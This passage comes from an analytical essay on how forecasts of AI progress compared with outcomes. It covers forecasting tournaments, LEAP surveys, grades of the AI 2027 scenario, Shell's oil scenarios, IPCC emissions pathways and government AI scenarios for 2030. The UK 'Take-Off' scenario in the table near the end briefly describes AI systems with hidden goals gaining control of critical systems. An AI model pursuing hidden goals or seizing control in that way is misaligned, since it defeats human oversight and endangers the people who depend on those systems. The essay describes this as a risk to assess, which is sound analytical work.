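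The organisers had hoped to use short-run accuracy to judge whose long-run forecasts deserve more trust, but the correlations between accuracy on the 38 questions and estimates of various risks by 2100 were all close to zero. Participants who thought catastrophe fairly likely were about as accurate as those who thought it very unlikely, so the tournament gives no reason yet to prefer either group's view of extreme outcomes.

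### Monthly forecasts from LEAP

The Forecasting Research Institute later began a larger project on AI alone, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which its *Introducing LEAP* describes as a three-year survey. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the survey collects numerical forecasts every month from experts, including computer scientists and economists, and from superforecasters and the general public. Repeating the survey lets researchers see how people change their minds as models improve.

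In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI and joined the panel in August 2025, compared some of the panel's forecasts with what happened. He concluded that superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI progress most, that AI experts had underestimated it less, and that the heads of AI companies had been slightly too optimistic. The table shows the main comparisons. The expert figures for FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems whose answers a computer can check, come from the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

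| Measure | Typical forecast | Todd's forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | 55% by 2027 and 75% by 2030 (experts) | 32% by end of 2026, 97% in 2030 | 40% by end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score (competitive programming) | Well below Todd's | 23% by end of 2026 | 53% by end of 2025 |
| Length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time (METR) | About 3 hours by end of 2026 | 6 hours by end of 2026 | 3 hours in April 2026 |
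| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $225 billion by end of 2026, for all frontier companies | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | 4% by end of 2025 | 12% by 2027 | 5.7% by end of 2025 |

On FrontierMath, AI passed the score experts had forecast for 2030 more than three years early. The forecast for use of AI at work was off by much less, and the actual figure fell within the range Todd had considered likely. Revenue is the only measure on which Todd may have been too optimistic. All five measures depend on the same few models, so the errors are not five separate failures of judgement.

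The METR forecasts show how a cautious guess can amount to predicting a slowdown. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that when the survey opened on 20 April 2026, the record stood at 1.5 hours. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year and the median superforecaster 3.5. The expert forecast implies one doubling about every seven months. At the recent pace METR estimates, one every four months, the figure would have been about six hours, which is what Todd predicted.

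Todd gives two explanations for forecasting too little progress on other measures. One is that, on a hard new test, going from 2% to 4% is as large a step as going from 10% to 20%. A score of 4% that doubles every six months reaches 64% in two years, while one that gains two points every six months reaches only 12%.

The other explanation is that Todd often chose a number halfway between two trends. In early 2025, it was unclear whether the faster progress seen since 2024 would continue or fall back to the older trend. AI stayed on the faster trend. Like the average of 2% and 15% economic growth, the halfway number described a result that neither trend would produce. Giving each trend half the probability would have scored better, even though it left out the middle. This lesson applies to a benchmark score with two plausible trends behind it. Extending it to AI's effect on society would require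 separate evidence that the effect has the same structure.

### Forecasters who expected fast progress

Todd's phrase "almost everyone" needs a qualification. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* scores forecasts from a survey of 421 people, most of them fairly new to the field. The website AI Digest recruited them largely through X and AI Digest's own newsletter. Half of them expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030, and three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that this would lead to something as bad as extinction.

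The forecasters were close on two tests of AI. Their median forecast for FrontierMath, a math test, at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. On RE-Bench, a set of machine learning research problems, they predicted 1.1, and the best score was 1.13. They underestimated AI's skill at cybersecurity competitions (a forecast of 62% against a result of 82%) and at simple computer tasks (60% against 72.6%), but overestimated its score on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test (88% against 80.9%).

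The forecasters did worse on AI's effects outside the laboratory. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualised revenue of $16 billion by the end of 2025, but the figure was $30.4 billion. They also expected 2% of Americans to name computers or technology as the country's most important problem, but only 0.6% did.

A group that mostly expected an extreme future predicted one year of benchmark scores well, but that alone does not make the extreme future more likely. Epoch AI found that respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 were no more accurate than those who expected them later, and if anything slightly less. Someone can expect test scores to climb quickly and still think the tests are weak evidence of how soon AI could replace workers.

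### Famous problems in mathematics

The largest error concerns mathematics. In December 2024, AI Impacts surveyed more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. This was the fourth round of a series that began in 2016, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*. By Todd's account, the researchers' median date for AI solving a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems, was about 2054. In 2000, a mathematics institute offered $1 million for a solution to each of these seven problems.

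In May 2026 an AI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. In *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (2026), one mathematician wrote that if a human had written the paper, they would have recommended it "without any hesitation" to the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the field's most selective journals. In September, AI also appears to have solved the Millennium problem on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, although Todd notes that formal validation could take several years. If the solution holds up, AI solved the problem less than two years after the survey and about 28 years before its median date.

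This was not an isolated success. *The Gold Rush in AI4Math* (2026), a survey of open problems that people had fully resolved with substantial help from AI, includes problems posed in 1933, 1943 and 1964. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) reports on 49 open problems that accompany the FrontierMath tests. By the autumn of 2026, AI had solved five alone and five with people, including one of the three problems whose solution would count as a breakthrough.

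Progress was still uneven. According to *Calabi-Yau at 50*, AI can now solve about 90% of well-defined research-level problems unaided, yet 39 of the 49 open problems remain unsolved. Todd had expected a gap between answering hard questions with known answers and finding something new. The gap exists, but AI crossed it much sooner than Todd expected. Todd had given a 7% chance of a solution to a Millennium Prize Problem by the end of 2027.

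How badly the surveyed researchers did depends on the probability they gave to early dates as well as on their median. Someone with a median of 2054 gives even odds that the event will happen before then, but might have given it a 10% or a 0.1% chance of happening by 2026. A proper score would treat those two forecasts very differently. For example, the 17 forecasters on Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?* (2024) had a median of December 2035 but still put a 26.5% chance on a date before 2030. That question requires AI to work independently and a peer-reviewed journal to publish the proof, so the date they were forecasting may be later than the date of the proof itself.

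A few people predicted such progress. Todd credits Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, with doing so in July 2025. Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of claims about AI, called Schmidt's prediction "pure fantasy".

### *AI 2027* and its grades

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) presents one continuous story about the near future, with many dates and quantities, whereas tournaments collect probabilities for separate questions. In the story, an invented company called OpenBrain builds AI agents that speed up its research until they produce superintelligence. The story then splits into a "race" ending and a more hopeful "slowdown" ending. Both are extreme outcomes in the sense used here, since superintelligence transforms the world in each. The scenario's stated aim was predictive accuracy, and it drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people.

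Many readers took the title of AI 2027 as a firm prediction that superintelligence would arrive in 2027. In a note added in November 2025, Kokotajlo and colleagues explained that 2027 had been their mode, the most likely year for AGI, and that their medians were somewhat later. The median is later than the mode when AGI could arrive long after the most likely year but not long before it. Suppose a forecaster gives 5% to 2026, 18% to 2027, 14% to 2028, 10% to 2029 and 8% to 2030, and spreads the other 45% over later years. The mode is 2027 and the median is 2030. This forecaster sees an 82% chance that AGI will not arrive in 2027, so someone who writes a scenario set in that year need not think that only extreme outcomes are possible.

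In February 2026, Kokotajlo's team graded its predictions for 2025. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) expresses the results as a pace, where 100% means events kept up with the scenario and 50% means they moved half as fast.

- **Overall.** Progress ran at 58–66% of the predicted pace when the team averaged over categories. Averaging over the 15 separate predictions gave 75%, or 84% at the median, but seven of the 15 concerned computing power, and the team thought that gave the subject too much weight.
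- **Coding tests.** The scenario had scores on SWE-bench Verified rising from 72% to 85% by the middle of 2025. The best model reached 74.5%.
- **Revenue.** OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion in the scenario.
- **Competition.** The leading American companies were at most about two months apart, not three to nine.

At 65% of the predicted pace, the 21 months between publication and the start of 2027 would become about 32, so the events predicted for 2027 would begin late that year and run until mid-2029. The team thought slower growth in computing power would delay them further.

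By the summer, the pace looked faster. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) put it at roughly 70–90%, up from 65%. The rise is not a clean measure of acceleration, because this grading left out the old predictions about benchmarks in mid-2025 and computing power in late 2025. Revenue was by then well ahead of the scenario. According to Todd, the scenario had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year by September 2026, while Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

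The predictions about politics and society were less accurate. In the scenario, China's government has brought the country's AI projects together and made computing power a priority by mid-2026, which had not happened. Leading companies were also less secure against hackers than the fictional one. The biggest miss was public attention to AI, which had barely changed according to the opinion survey the team used to measure it. The team wondered whether it should have chosen a better measure, because people seemed to be thinking about AI much more than a year earlier. A commenter trusted the survey more than the team's impression, arguing that people who work on AI mostly notice others who care about it.

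### What critics say about the grading

An essay in the newsletter Second Thoughts objected that the 65% figure rests mostly on measures such as benchmark scores and data-centre construction, which are only loosely related to what AI can do in practice. It argued that the most important measure is how much AI speeds up AI research, where the team had graded progress at only 17% of the predicted pace. Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario, replied in the comments that they had lowered their estimate of how much AI was already helping when the story began. This shifted the whole trend line down, they said, but its slope was close to what they had expected. Lifland added that nobody can observe the speedup directly.

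The 17% figure may also be out of date. In the scenario, AI makes software research 1.9 times as fast by the end of 2026. METR's assessment in November was that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. This suggests that actual progress has moved closer to the scenario, though METR measured the improvement of models and not the speed of research.

A commenter on the same essay argued that *AI 2027* tells two stories, and that the first can come true without the second. In the first, life goes on much as before until early 2027. In the second, AI leaps from doing well on tests to doing most office work. Every prediction graded so far belongs to the first story, so better grades on those predictions would not show that the second will come true. The commenter also thought the scenario badly underestimated the unrest that mass unemployment would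 cause, which might lead voters to demand the closure of AI companies.

The essay claimed that people who expect an explosion and people who expect something messier make much the same predictions about the period before "strong AGI", meaning AI that outdoes the best people at virtually everything. Lifland thought that went too far and expected some useful evidence before then, though probably nothing obvious enough to change many minds. The grades count against anyone who said in 2025 that the scenario's early steps were absurd. They are much weaker evidence about whether a period of large but manageable change will follow, or how long it would last.

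### Fast progress and a slow economy

AI's abilities grew faster than most forecasters expected, but its measurable effect on the economy stayed small. Todd notes that most forecasters, Todd included, had expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now, and there have been none. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. About 69% of firms used AI, but nine in ten executives said it had not affected employment or productivity at their own firm over the previous three years. They expected AI to raise productivity by an average of 1.4% over the next three years. The survey predates the strongest models of 2026, so it cannot rule out a larger effect since then.

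AI companies' revenue grew faster than nearly everyone expected, which shows that customers find AI useful. But the essay in Second Thoughts argues that revenue is still lower than benchmark scores would lead one to expect, and takes this as a sign that firms struggle to fit AI into their work and that its abilities are more uneven than the tests suggest.

The records of individual forecasters show the same split. In *Forecasting alpha is running out*, Nardo (2026) reviews the predictions in Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario, *What 2026 Looks Like*. The technical predictions, including chatbots that write notes to themselves before answering and training runs costing more than $100 million, mostly held up, but the political, geopolitical and cultural ones mostly did not. Nardo worries that politics and the economy will increasingly determine how AI turns out, making a reputation earned by extending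 technical trends a less reliable guide to whose forecasts to trust.

The small economic effects do not favour forecasts of gradual change over *AI 2027*, which also predicted that most of society would carry on as usual in 2026. They do count against anyone who thought that each gain in capability would change the economy almost at once. A lag between gains in capability and economic change gives intermediate outcomes more time, unless AI becomes able to do the work of adapting other organisations to it.

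Fast progress in AI capabilities counts most clearly against a stall. Someone who gave a 60% probability to AI staying near its 2022 level would now have to lower it substantially and move the difference to intermediate outcomes, superintelligence or both.

Forecasters can greatly underestimate the speed of AI progress without overestimating the probability of intermediate outcomes. That probability is the chance of great social change minus the chance that civilisation is remade or ended. Faster progress raises both chances, so it doesn't necessarily lower the difference between them. The figures below are invented and show a forecaster who expects everything sooner after the surprises of 2026.

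| Date | Forecast | Great social change by then | Civilisation remade or ended by then | Intermediate outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | Before | 40% | 5% | 35% |
| 2030 | After | 70% | 15% | 55% |
| 2045 | Before | 90% | 50% | 40% |
| 2045 | After | 95% | 75% | 20% |

This forecaster had given intermediate outcomes too little probability for 2030 and too much for 2045, and both errors came from expecting slow progress. At later dates, the probability of an intermediate outcome depends on the time between great social change and the remaking of civilisation. If AI becomes capable 20 years sooner but society still takes 30 years to absorb it, the intermediate period starts earlier and lasts just as long. If research feedback shortens that time to two years, intermediate outcomes become very unlikely at most dates.

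No resolved question in these surveys measures that interval, and solving a Millennium problem reveals little about it. The superforecasters' record still gives some reason to distrust very low probabilities for extreme outcomes. They underestimated the pace of progress on all four AI measures in the XPT and may also underestimate the pace of later changes. Anyone relying on their estimates should probably raise the chance of both great social change and a remade civilisation. But the record does not show how much to raise either, and a forecaster who raises only the chance of an extreme outcome assumes that the interval is short.

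## What scenario planning has and has not achieved

Forecasting tournaments have asked almost nothing about how long a world greatly changed by AI would last before something remade or ended it. Scenario planners do describe such worlds in detail, but most decline to say how likely they are. Their method has four steps:

1. Choose the driving forces that matter most and are hardest to predict.
2. Combine them in different ways, discarding combinations that make no sense.
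3. Write a few contrasting stories about how the remaining combinations could come about.
4. Test each plan against every story.

Pierre Wack, who later led scenario work at the oil company Royal Dutch Shell, tried a simple version of scenario planning at its French subsidiary around 1970. *Scenarios* (Wack, 1985) describes four scenarios built from two uncertainties: whether natural gas would be plentiful or scarce, and whether France would open its oil market or keep protecting national companies. The scenarios were of little use because each pointed to an obvious strategy, and those strategies conflicted.

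Wack concluded that planners must first separate what is uncertain from what is already bound to happen. For example, once heavy monsoon rain falls on the upper Ganges, planners know that the towns downstream will see its effects within days.

### Why planners leave out probabilities

Herman Kahn, who later co-wrote the 1967 list of "very likely" innovations, developed scenarios in the 1950s at RAND, a research organisation that advised the US military. A similar practice developed in France. Wilkinson and Kupers (2013), in *Living in the Futures*, write that the American approach came to emphasise probabilities, while the French approach came to emphasise what ought to happen. Wack and his colleague Ted Newland knew both traditions but followed neither, requiring only that a scenario be plausible.

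Planners give several reasons for not assigning probabilities to scenarios. Wack thought forecasts were dangerous because they are so often right. Most forecasts assume that tomorrow will resemble today, so managers learn to trust them and still rely on them when the world changes. Some planners also think the future of a subject like AI is too uncertain for probabilities to mean much, since nobody knows even the full range of outcomes. Scenarios also often overlap and leave gaps between them, so their probabilities would not have to add up to 100%.

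A decision can depend on a probability that nobody has stated. Suppose a precaution costs £2 million, and going without it would lose £10 million in one of four scenarios and nothing in the others. For a planner who wants the lowest average cost, the precaution is worth buying only if that scenario is more than 20% likely. If the people who wrote the scenarios refuse to give a probability, each reader has to guess whether it is above 20%.

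According to Wilkinson and Kupers, sets of three scenarios were common at Shell by the mid-1970s, but managers tended to pick the "middle way" as a best guess. From 1989 Shell normally wrote two. Leaving out the middle scenario was a way to make managers think, not a judgment about how likely a middle outcome was. A reader who saw only the two scenarios could easily mistake them for a forecast that middle outcomes were unlikely.

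Shell did not want to pair a good scenario with a bad one. Wilkinson and Kupers explain that managers learn nothing from a perfect future and that nobody wants to spend time imagining a dreadful one. Utopia and extinction, the usual pair in debates about AI, have the same defects when used for planning.

### What Shell foresaw before 1973

In October 1973 Arab oil producers embargoed countries that had supported Israel in the Yom Kippur War, and oil prices soared. In the popular account, given in Shell (2013), Shell's decision makers were "mentally prepared for the worst because they had already imagined ...". Documents from the time support part of this account.

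In September 1972 Wack's team showed senior managers six scenarios in two families.

| Scenarios | What they assumed | Wack's view |
|---|---|---|
| A1, A2, A3 | Oil supply is disrupted around 1975, and markets solve the problem, governments do, or nobody does | Most likely |
| B1 | About ten years of weak growth hold down demand for oil | Implausible |
| B2 | Producers and consumers make concessions, and the world muddles through | "Totally artificial" |
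| B3 | Companies find vast new reserves, producers pump as much as consumers want, and no crisis interrupts supply | Would take three miracles |

Wack's team based its case for the A family on what each oil producer wanted. Countries with very large reserves, such as Saudi Arabia, could not usefully spend much more money, while countries that needed the money had smaller reserves. No country had both the oil and the motive to keep expanding production, so the team expected producers to limit production and prices to rise.

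The team got the direction and mechanism right but was less accurate about the date and size. The disruption came about two years earlier than the team expected. *A History of Energy and Societal Scenarios for a World in Transition* (Jefferson, 2022) reports that the highest oil price in Shell's January 1973 scenarios was $6.15 a barrel. Jefferson, who joined Shell as chief economist a year later, had privately guessed $10–12, in line with the actual rise. Probabilities had not helped Shell either. A January 1971 paper with "probabilistic" in its title apparently allowed for no price above $2.75 by 1975.

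During 1973 the team went further and treated the disruption as certain. It dropped the B family, including the scenario of muddling through, and kept two "phantom" scenarios, in which the crisis came 5 or 15 years late, to measure how much Shell would regret preparing too soon. The prediction was all-or-nothing in that it treated one outcome as certain, and it came true. The case shows that a forecaster with a good causal argument can be right to dismiss a comfortable intermediate outcome. We can't tell from this case how often such arguments succeed, since people remember Shell's scenarios largely because this prediction came true.

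Shell's response to its 1972 scenarios, which anticipated an oil crisis, was mixed. Wack found that at most a third of its important decision centres acted on them, and the embargo itself convinced many of the rest. The company then gave its national businesses more independence, which Wack believed helped them adjust. In 1981, when rivals were stockpiling oil after the Iran–Iraq war broke out, Shell sold its surplus before prices collapsed. The early scenarios also led it to invest in coal and nuclear power as alternatives to oil. It bought a half share in a nuclear reactor business in 1973, but by 1981 it had concluded that the reactor could not be built at a profit, and it sold its share.

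Wilkinson, a former Shell scenario planner, and Kupers, a former Shell executive, interviewed almost every surviving veteran of the company's scenario programme. They found no solid examples of Shell anticipating events better than other companies did. They think its global scenarios helped only indirectly, by exposing assumptions and making managers more comfortable with uncertainty. The historian Madureira credits Wack and Newland with guessing what was coming, but gives equal credit to James Akins, an American diplomat.

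Scenarios can also be used to persuade. According to *Ghost in a Shell* (2021), a history that draws on Shell's scenario archives, the company showed its first scenarios to British and American policymakers to alert them to the growing power of the oil-exporting countries. Its early scenario work contrasted a prosperous world of free trade with a conflict-ridden one in which governments controlled the oil industry. Such a contrast makes the first future look like the only alternative to the second. Anyone shown only two AI futures should therefore ask what the author wants done.

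### How scenarios change people's estimates

Researchers have run few controlled tests of whether scenarios improve judgement. In 1993 Schoemaker reported four experiments, two of them on how sure people were of their estimates. Business students gave ranges for quantities they cared about, such as a company's profit margin or market share, and widened those ranges after working with scenarios. There was no control group, so practice or a second look at the question might explain some of the change.

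In *Confidence and Uncertainty in Judgmental Forecasting* (1996), Kuhn and Sniezek asked psychology undergraduates to forecast quantities such as Chicago's murder rate and the world's population over five decades. Students who had read one or more scenarios were more confident than a control group that had read none.

Neither result favours intermediate outcomes in general. Wider ranges would lead someone nearly sure of superintelligence to give intermediate outcomes more weight, but would lead someone nearly sure of an intermediate outcome to give the extremes more weight. Greater confidence would make each of them surer of the outcome they already expected.

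*Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions* (Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues, 2014) was a larger study of people making real decisions. The researchers ran workshops for American transport agencies that were choosing roads, railways and port facilities for the next 30 years. The participants included company owners, transport executives and government planners. Each participant first said whether the agency should make each investment and how sure they were. The researchers then randomly assigned people to one of three or four scenarios, balancing the groups by type of employer. Each group spent the morning judging the investments under its own scenario, and everyone compared results in the afternoon.

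| | State transport department | Ocean port |
|---|---|---|
| Investments considered | 16 | 15 |
| Pairs of before-and-after judgements | 343 | 285 |
| Judgements that changed | 55% | 69% |
| Confidence before | 46% "highly certain" | 0.811 on average |
| Confidence after | 46% "highly certain" | 0.814 on average |

In the study by Phadnis and colleagues, more than half of the judgements changed, but overall confidence hardly moved. People became keener on an investment if it had done well in their scenario and less keen if it had done badly. After seeing several scenarios, they also preferred more flexible ways of investing. The study had no control group, because the agencies needed everyone's advice. It gives no reason to expect that scenarios generally move estimates towards the middle or away from it. It does suggest that the choice of scenarios matters, because people's judgements follow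 the scenario they have worked with.

Reading contrasting scenarios can make people's forecasts more extreme. *Contrast effects in judgmental forecasting* reports experiments in which people made forecasts based on an optimistic or a pessimistic scenario. Those who had also seen the opposite scenario made more extreme forecasts in the direction of their own, and were more confident in them. A forecaster who reads a utopian and a catastrophic account of AI side by side may therefore imagine each as more extreme than if they had read it alone, which would tend to make intermediate forecasts less common.

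Philip Tetlock described a different problem in *Expert Political Judgment*. Experts estimated the probabilities of several possible futures for Canada and Japan, then worked through detailed ways each could happen and estimated the probabilities again. The estimates rose until they added up to more than one, which is impossible for outcomes that exclude each other. This was the unpacking effect again, on a larger scale. Foxes, the eclectic thinkers who had been the better forecasters, inflated their estimates more than hedgehogs did because they could imagine routes to more outcomes.

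Scenarios can make the outcomes they describe seem more likely without providing new evidence, so they raise the probability of intermediate outcomes only if some of them describe those outcomes. Suppose a forecaster begins with 45% for a stall, 10% for an intermediate outcome and 45% for superintelligence remaking the world. After reading scenarios about the two extremes, the forecaster raises each to 60%, for a total of 130%. Scaling back to 100% lowers the intermediate outcome to about 8%. If the forecaster also reads scenarios about intermediate outcomes and raises their probability to 30%, the total is 150%, and scaling back leaves them with 20%.

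### What happened to greenhouse gas emissions

Climate research offers the best-measured test of scenario ranges. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews the science for governments, has used several generations of emissions scenarios since 1990, and researchers can compare them with actual emissions. *An assessment of the performance of scenarios against historical global emissions for IPCC reports* (Pedersen et al., 2021) does this for carbon dioxide from fossil fuels and industry. From 1990 to 2018, global emissions stayed fairly close to the medium scenarios in every generation, and if anything ran a little above the middle of the range.

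The medium scenarios got total global emissions roughly right, but partly because their errors cancelled out. Emissions in richer countries followed the sustainability scenarios, while emissions in the rest of the world followed the rapid-growth scenarios, so the medium scenarios described neither group well.

The result applies only partly to AI. Power stations and vehicles last for years, so high and low emissions pathways separate slowly, and three decades is a weak test of scenarios that run to 2100. Global emissions are also a sum, so one country's restraint can offset another's growth. AI's effect on employment may add up in the same way, but the risk of losing control of a superintelligence does not, because caution in nine laboratories would not offset a disaster in the tenth.

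Climate scientists have also argued about whether scenarios need probabilities. In 2000 the IPCC published 40 scenarios and declined to say which were more likely. The following year it projected warming of 1.4–5.8°C by 2100. Stephen Schneider objected in *Nature* that policymakers could not tell how seriously to take the top of that range, and that if experts gave no probabilities, other people would make up their own. Arnulf Grübler and Nebojsa Nakicenovic, who had helped write the scenarios, replied that emissions depend on human choices, which have no frequencies of the kind natural scientists measure. They feared that probabilities from experts would hide the uncertainty.

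Schneider's worry proved justified. In *Emissions – the 'business as usual' story is misleading*, Hausfather and Peters (2020) criticised the widespread use of RCP8.5, the highest of a later set of four pathways, to show what would happen without further climate policy. Its designers had meant it to explore a high-emissions future. It implied a fivefold increase in coal use by 2100 and almost 5°C of warming, while existing policies pointed to about 3°C. Hausfather and Peters asked scenario developers to say how likely their pathways were.

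Schwalm, Glendon and Duffy (2020) defended RCP8.5 because total emissions since 2005 had been within 1% of its projection. Hausfather and Peters replied that the match depended on land-use emissions, and that RCP8.5 was already too high for fossil fuel emissions. Both sides could cite the emissions record because the pathways had barely diverged by 2020. The dispute shows how many readers can come to treat an extreme scenario without a probability as their default forecast, and the same could happen with a middle scenario.

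A better reason to expect middling results in some subjects is that independent uncertainties tend to offset one another. Suppose two forces are each equally likely to be low, medium or high, scoring 0, 1 or 2 points. If they are independent, the total is 0 or 4 two times in nine, which leaves a 78% chance of something in between. If they always move together, that chance falls to 33%. So the likelihood of middling social effects from AI depends partly on how closely the forces behind them are linked. If more capable AI brings faster adoption, weaker human control and fiercer competition between states, extreme outcomes are more likely than they would be if these forces were independent.

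### The official AI scenarios

Popular accounts of AI tend to describe utopia or catastrophe. In *Exploring Artificial Intelligence Futures*, Avin (2024) describes this pattern using the biologist Drew Endy's phrase "the half pipe of doom" and calls for more attention to the outcomes in between. Governments have started to give these intermediate outcomes more attention.

In June 2026, Britain's Government Office for Science published *AI Scenarios 2030*, a set of five scenarios that updates its 2023 set. More than 70 experts helped to choose five uncertainties for the earlier set. Giving each uncertainty two extreme values produced 32 combinations. The office threw out the incoherent ones, which left 13, and experts voted for the five they found most diverse and informative. For the new set, the office made job losses and AI adoption separate uncertainties, bringing the total to six, and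 rewrote the stories.

| AI capability in 2030 | Scenario | Effect on society |
|---|---|---|
| Better than people at a minority of cognitive tasks | Slow Burn | Little economic gain; job losses limited to certain roles and sectors |
| The same | Open Frontier | Modest economic gain; considerable job losses; widespread malicious use |
| Equal to most people at most cognitive tasks | Augmented Growth | Economic boom; people still oversee most tasks; many new jobs |
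| The same | Transformation Economy | Large-scale loss of office work; most profits go abroad |
| Better than experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | Take-Off | Decades of science in a few years; AI systems with hidden goals gain control of critical systems |

The office treats the likelihood of each scenario as outside its scope. It groups the scenarios in order of how fast AI improves, not by how likely they are. It also says the future could combine elements of several scenarios or move from one to another.

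Open Frontier, Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy are all intermediate outcomes as defined earlier. Slow Burn may involve too little social change to qualify, and Take-Off is close to the upper extreme. A reader who gave the five scenarios equal probability would put at least 60% on intermediate outcomes, but only because of how the office divided up the future. The experts had voted for a varied set of scenarios rather than the most likely ones. None of the scenarios describes a true stall in AI progress. Even the lowest capability score means AI systems "substantially more capable than those available today", and in Slow Burn AI writes nearly all code by 2030.

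Two other choices limit how well the scenarios cover intermediate outcomes. The scenarios leave out any new action by the British government so that officials can test policies against them, although a real government would probably react to mass unemployment. They also generally assume that more capable AI leads to more adoption. The office acknowledges that very capable AI could coexist with low adoption if laws, organisations or public distrust got in the way. None of the five scenarios centres on that possibility, although it is close to the future Narayanan and Kapoor expect.

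In *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, written for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026) describe four paths, in which AI progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. They consider all four plausible and assign no probabilities. The experts they consulted mostly described, with low confidence, levels of ability that matched the paths in which progress slows or continues. The project interviewed nine specialists, so this is modest evidence for a middling level of AI capability in 2030, and much weaker evidence about AI's effect on society.

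The OECD's scenarios for AI in 2030 used evidence up to October 2025. In the scenario where progress slows, AI in 2030 can do well-defined tasks that take people hours or days. AI had reached part of that scenario by February 2026, about four years early. The Government Office for Science cites METR's estimate that the best models could by then succeed about half the time on software tasks that take a person 12 hours. However, software is one of AI's strongest subjects, and a model that succeeds half the time is not reliable.

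### Joining scenarios to scored questions

In the *Foreign Affairs* article *A Better Crystal Ball* (2020), Peter Scoblic and Philip Tetlock proposed using scenarios and forecasts together. Scenario planners would imagine several very different futures, identify events that would show early which one was approaching, and turn those events into clusters of precise questions with dates. Forecasters would give probabilities, update them as news arrived, and be scored once the answers were known. The scenarios would keep forecasters from asking only familiar questions, and the scores would show which forecasters deserved trust.

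For AI, the difficulty is finding questions whose answers help distinguish an intermediate outcome from an extreme one. Suppose a forecaster starts by giving equal probabilities to a stall, an intermediate outcome and a transformed civilisation by 2040. The table shows invented probabilities that each of two questions would be answered "yes" in each of those futures.

| Question | Stall | Intermediate | Remade |
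|---|---|---|---|
| Can AI do month-long software projects by 2028? | 10% | 80% | 90% |
| Does AI progress keep accelerating through 2029 with computing power held fixed? | 5% | 20% | 80% |

If the answer to the first question is yes, the probability of a stall falls from 33% to about 6%, while the intermediate outcome rises to 44% and the remade civilisation to 50%. The forecaster has learned a lot about whether AI will stall but almost nothing about which of the other two outcomes will happen. If the answer to the second question is then no, the intermediate outcome rises to 70% and the remade civilisation falls to 20%. If it is yes, the intermediate outcome falls to 18% and the remade civilisation rises to 81%.

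The scores would test only how well somebody predicts the answers in 2028 and 2029. The chances in the table, which connect those answers to the state of society in 2040, would still be a matter of judgement. A forecaster can at least write those chances down before the answers arrive, so that nobody can later claim that every result fitted their favourite scenario.

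## How much probability forecasters now give the middle

Some surveys already ask forecasters to divide their probability among ordered levels of AI's effect on society, which the earlier tournaments did not do. The answers appear to show wide belief in intermediate outcomes, although the size of the middle depends heavily on which levels a reader counts as intermediate, and averaging extreme forecasts can produce a moderate-looking result.

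### Electricity, the Industrial Revolution or something larger

In spring 2026, participants in LEAP, a repeated survey of AI forecasts, estimated how AI's net impact on society by the end of 2040 would compare with that of past technologies. They gave a probability to each of six levels on the "technological Richter scale" proposed by the statistician Nate Silver. Like the earthquake scale, it is roughly logarithmic, so each level represents a much larger impact than the one below. The table shows the experts' average probabilities.

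| Level | Examples | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5–6: technology of the month or year | A leading brand of windscreen wiper; the video recorder | 16% | About 5–10% |
| 7: technology of the decade | Credit cards, social media | 21% | About 20–25% |
| 8: technology of the century | Electricity, cars | 31% | 35% |
| 9: technology of the millennium | Farming, the Industrial Revolution | 32% for levels 9 and 10 together | 24% |
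| 10: an event that alters the fate of the planet | The rise of humans | | 11% |

The 2025 figures are calculated from totals in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*. For 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute gives probabilities for only the top three levels, which leaves 30% for the rest. It also gives the experts' average level, 8.06, which is possible only if most of the 30% is on level 7. The split is approximate because the average covers only experts who answered in both years.

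Over nine months, the probability of an impact below level 8 fell from 37% to 30%. Superforecasters moved further, raising their average level from 7.50 to 7.89, and ended up with nearly the same probabilities as the experts for the top three levels. The general public's average hardly changed, rising from 7.18 to 7.25.

The probability experts give the middle depends on which levels it includes. Level 8 clearly belongs, since electricity and cars changed society a great deal but left states, markets and laws recognisable. Experts give that level 35%. Level 9 is hard to place. The Industrial Revolution transformed work, cities and politics over several generations, and a change of that size by 2040 might count as remaking civilisation. Including level 9 raises the total to 59%. Level 7 may be too small to count, because social media is hardly a change on the scale of electricity, but including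 it as well raises the total to about 80%. Level 10 is an extreme and is left out.

On any of these counts, the average expert rejects the claim that intermediate outcomes are nearly impossible. But nobody will score the answers, because the organisers consider the question inherently subjective. They instead offered $200 prizes for the most thoughtful explanations. The forecasts also predate METR's finding that progress at Anthropic had doubled in speed, and the panel has mostly underestimated AI.

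### Three scenarios for 2030

LEAP's first survey, in summer 2025, also described three levels of AI progress by the end of 2030.

- **Slow.** AI is a capable assistant. It can do about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, but scientific breakthroughs still come almost entirely from people.
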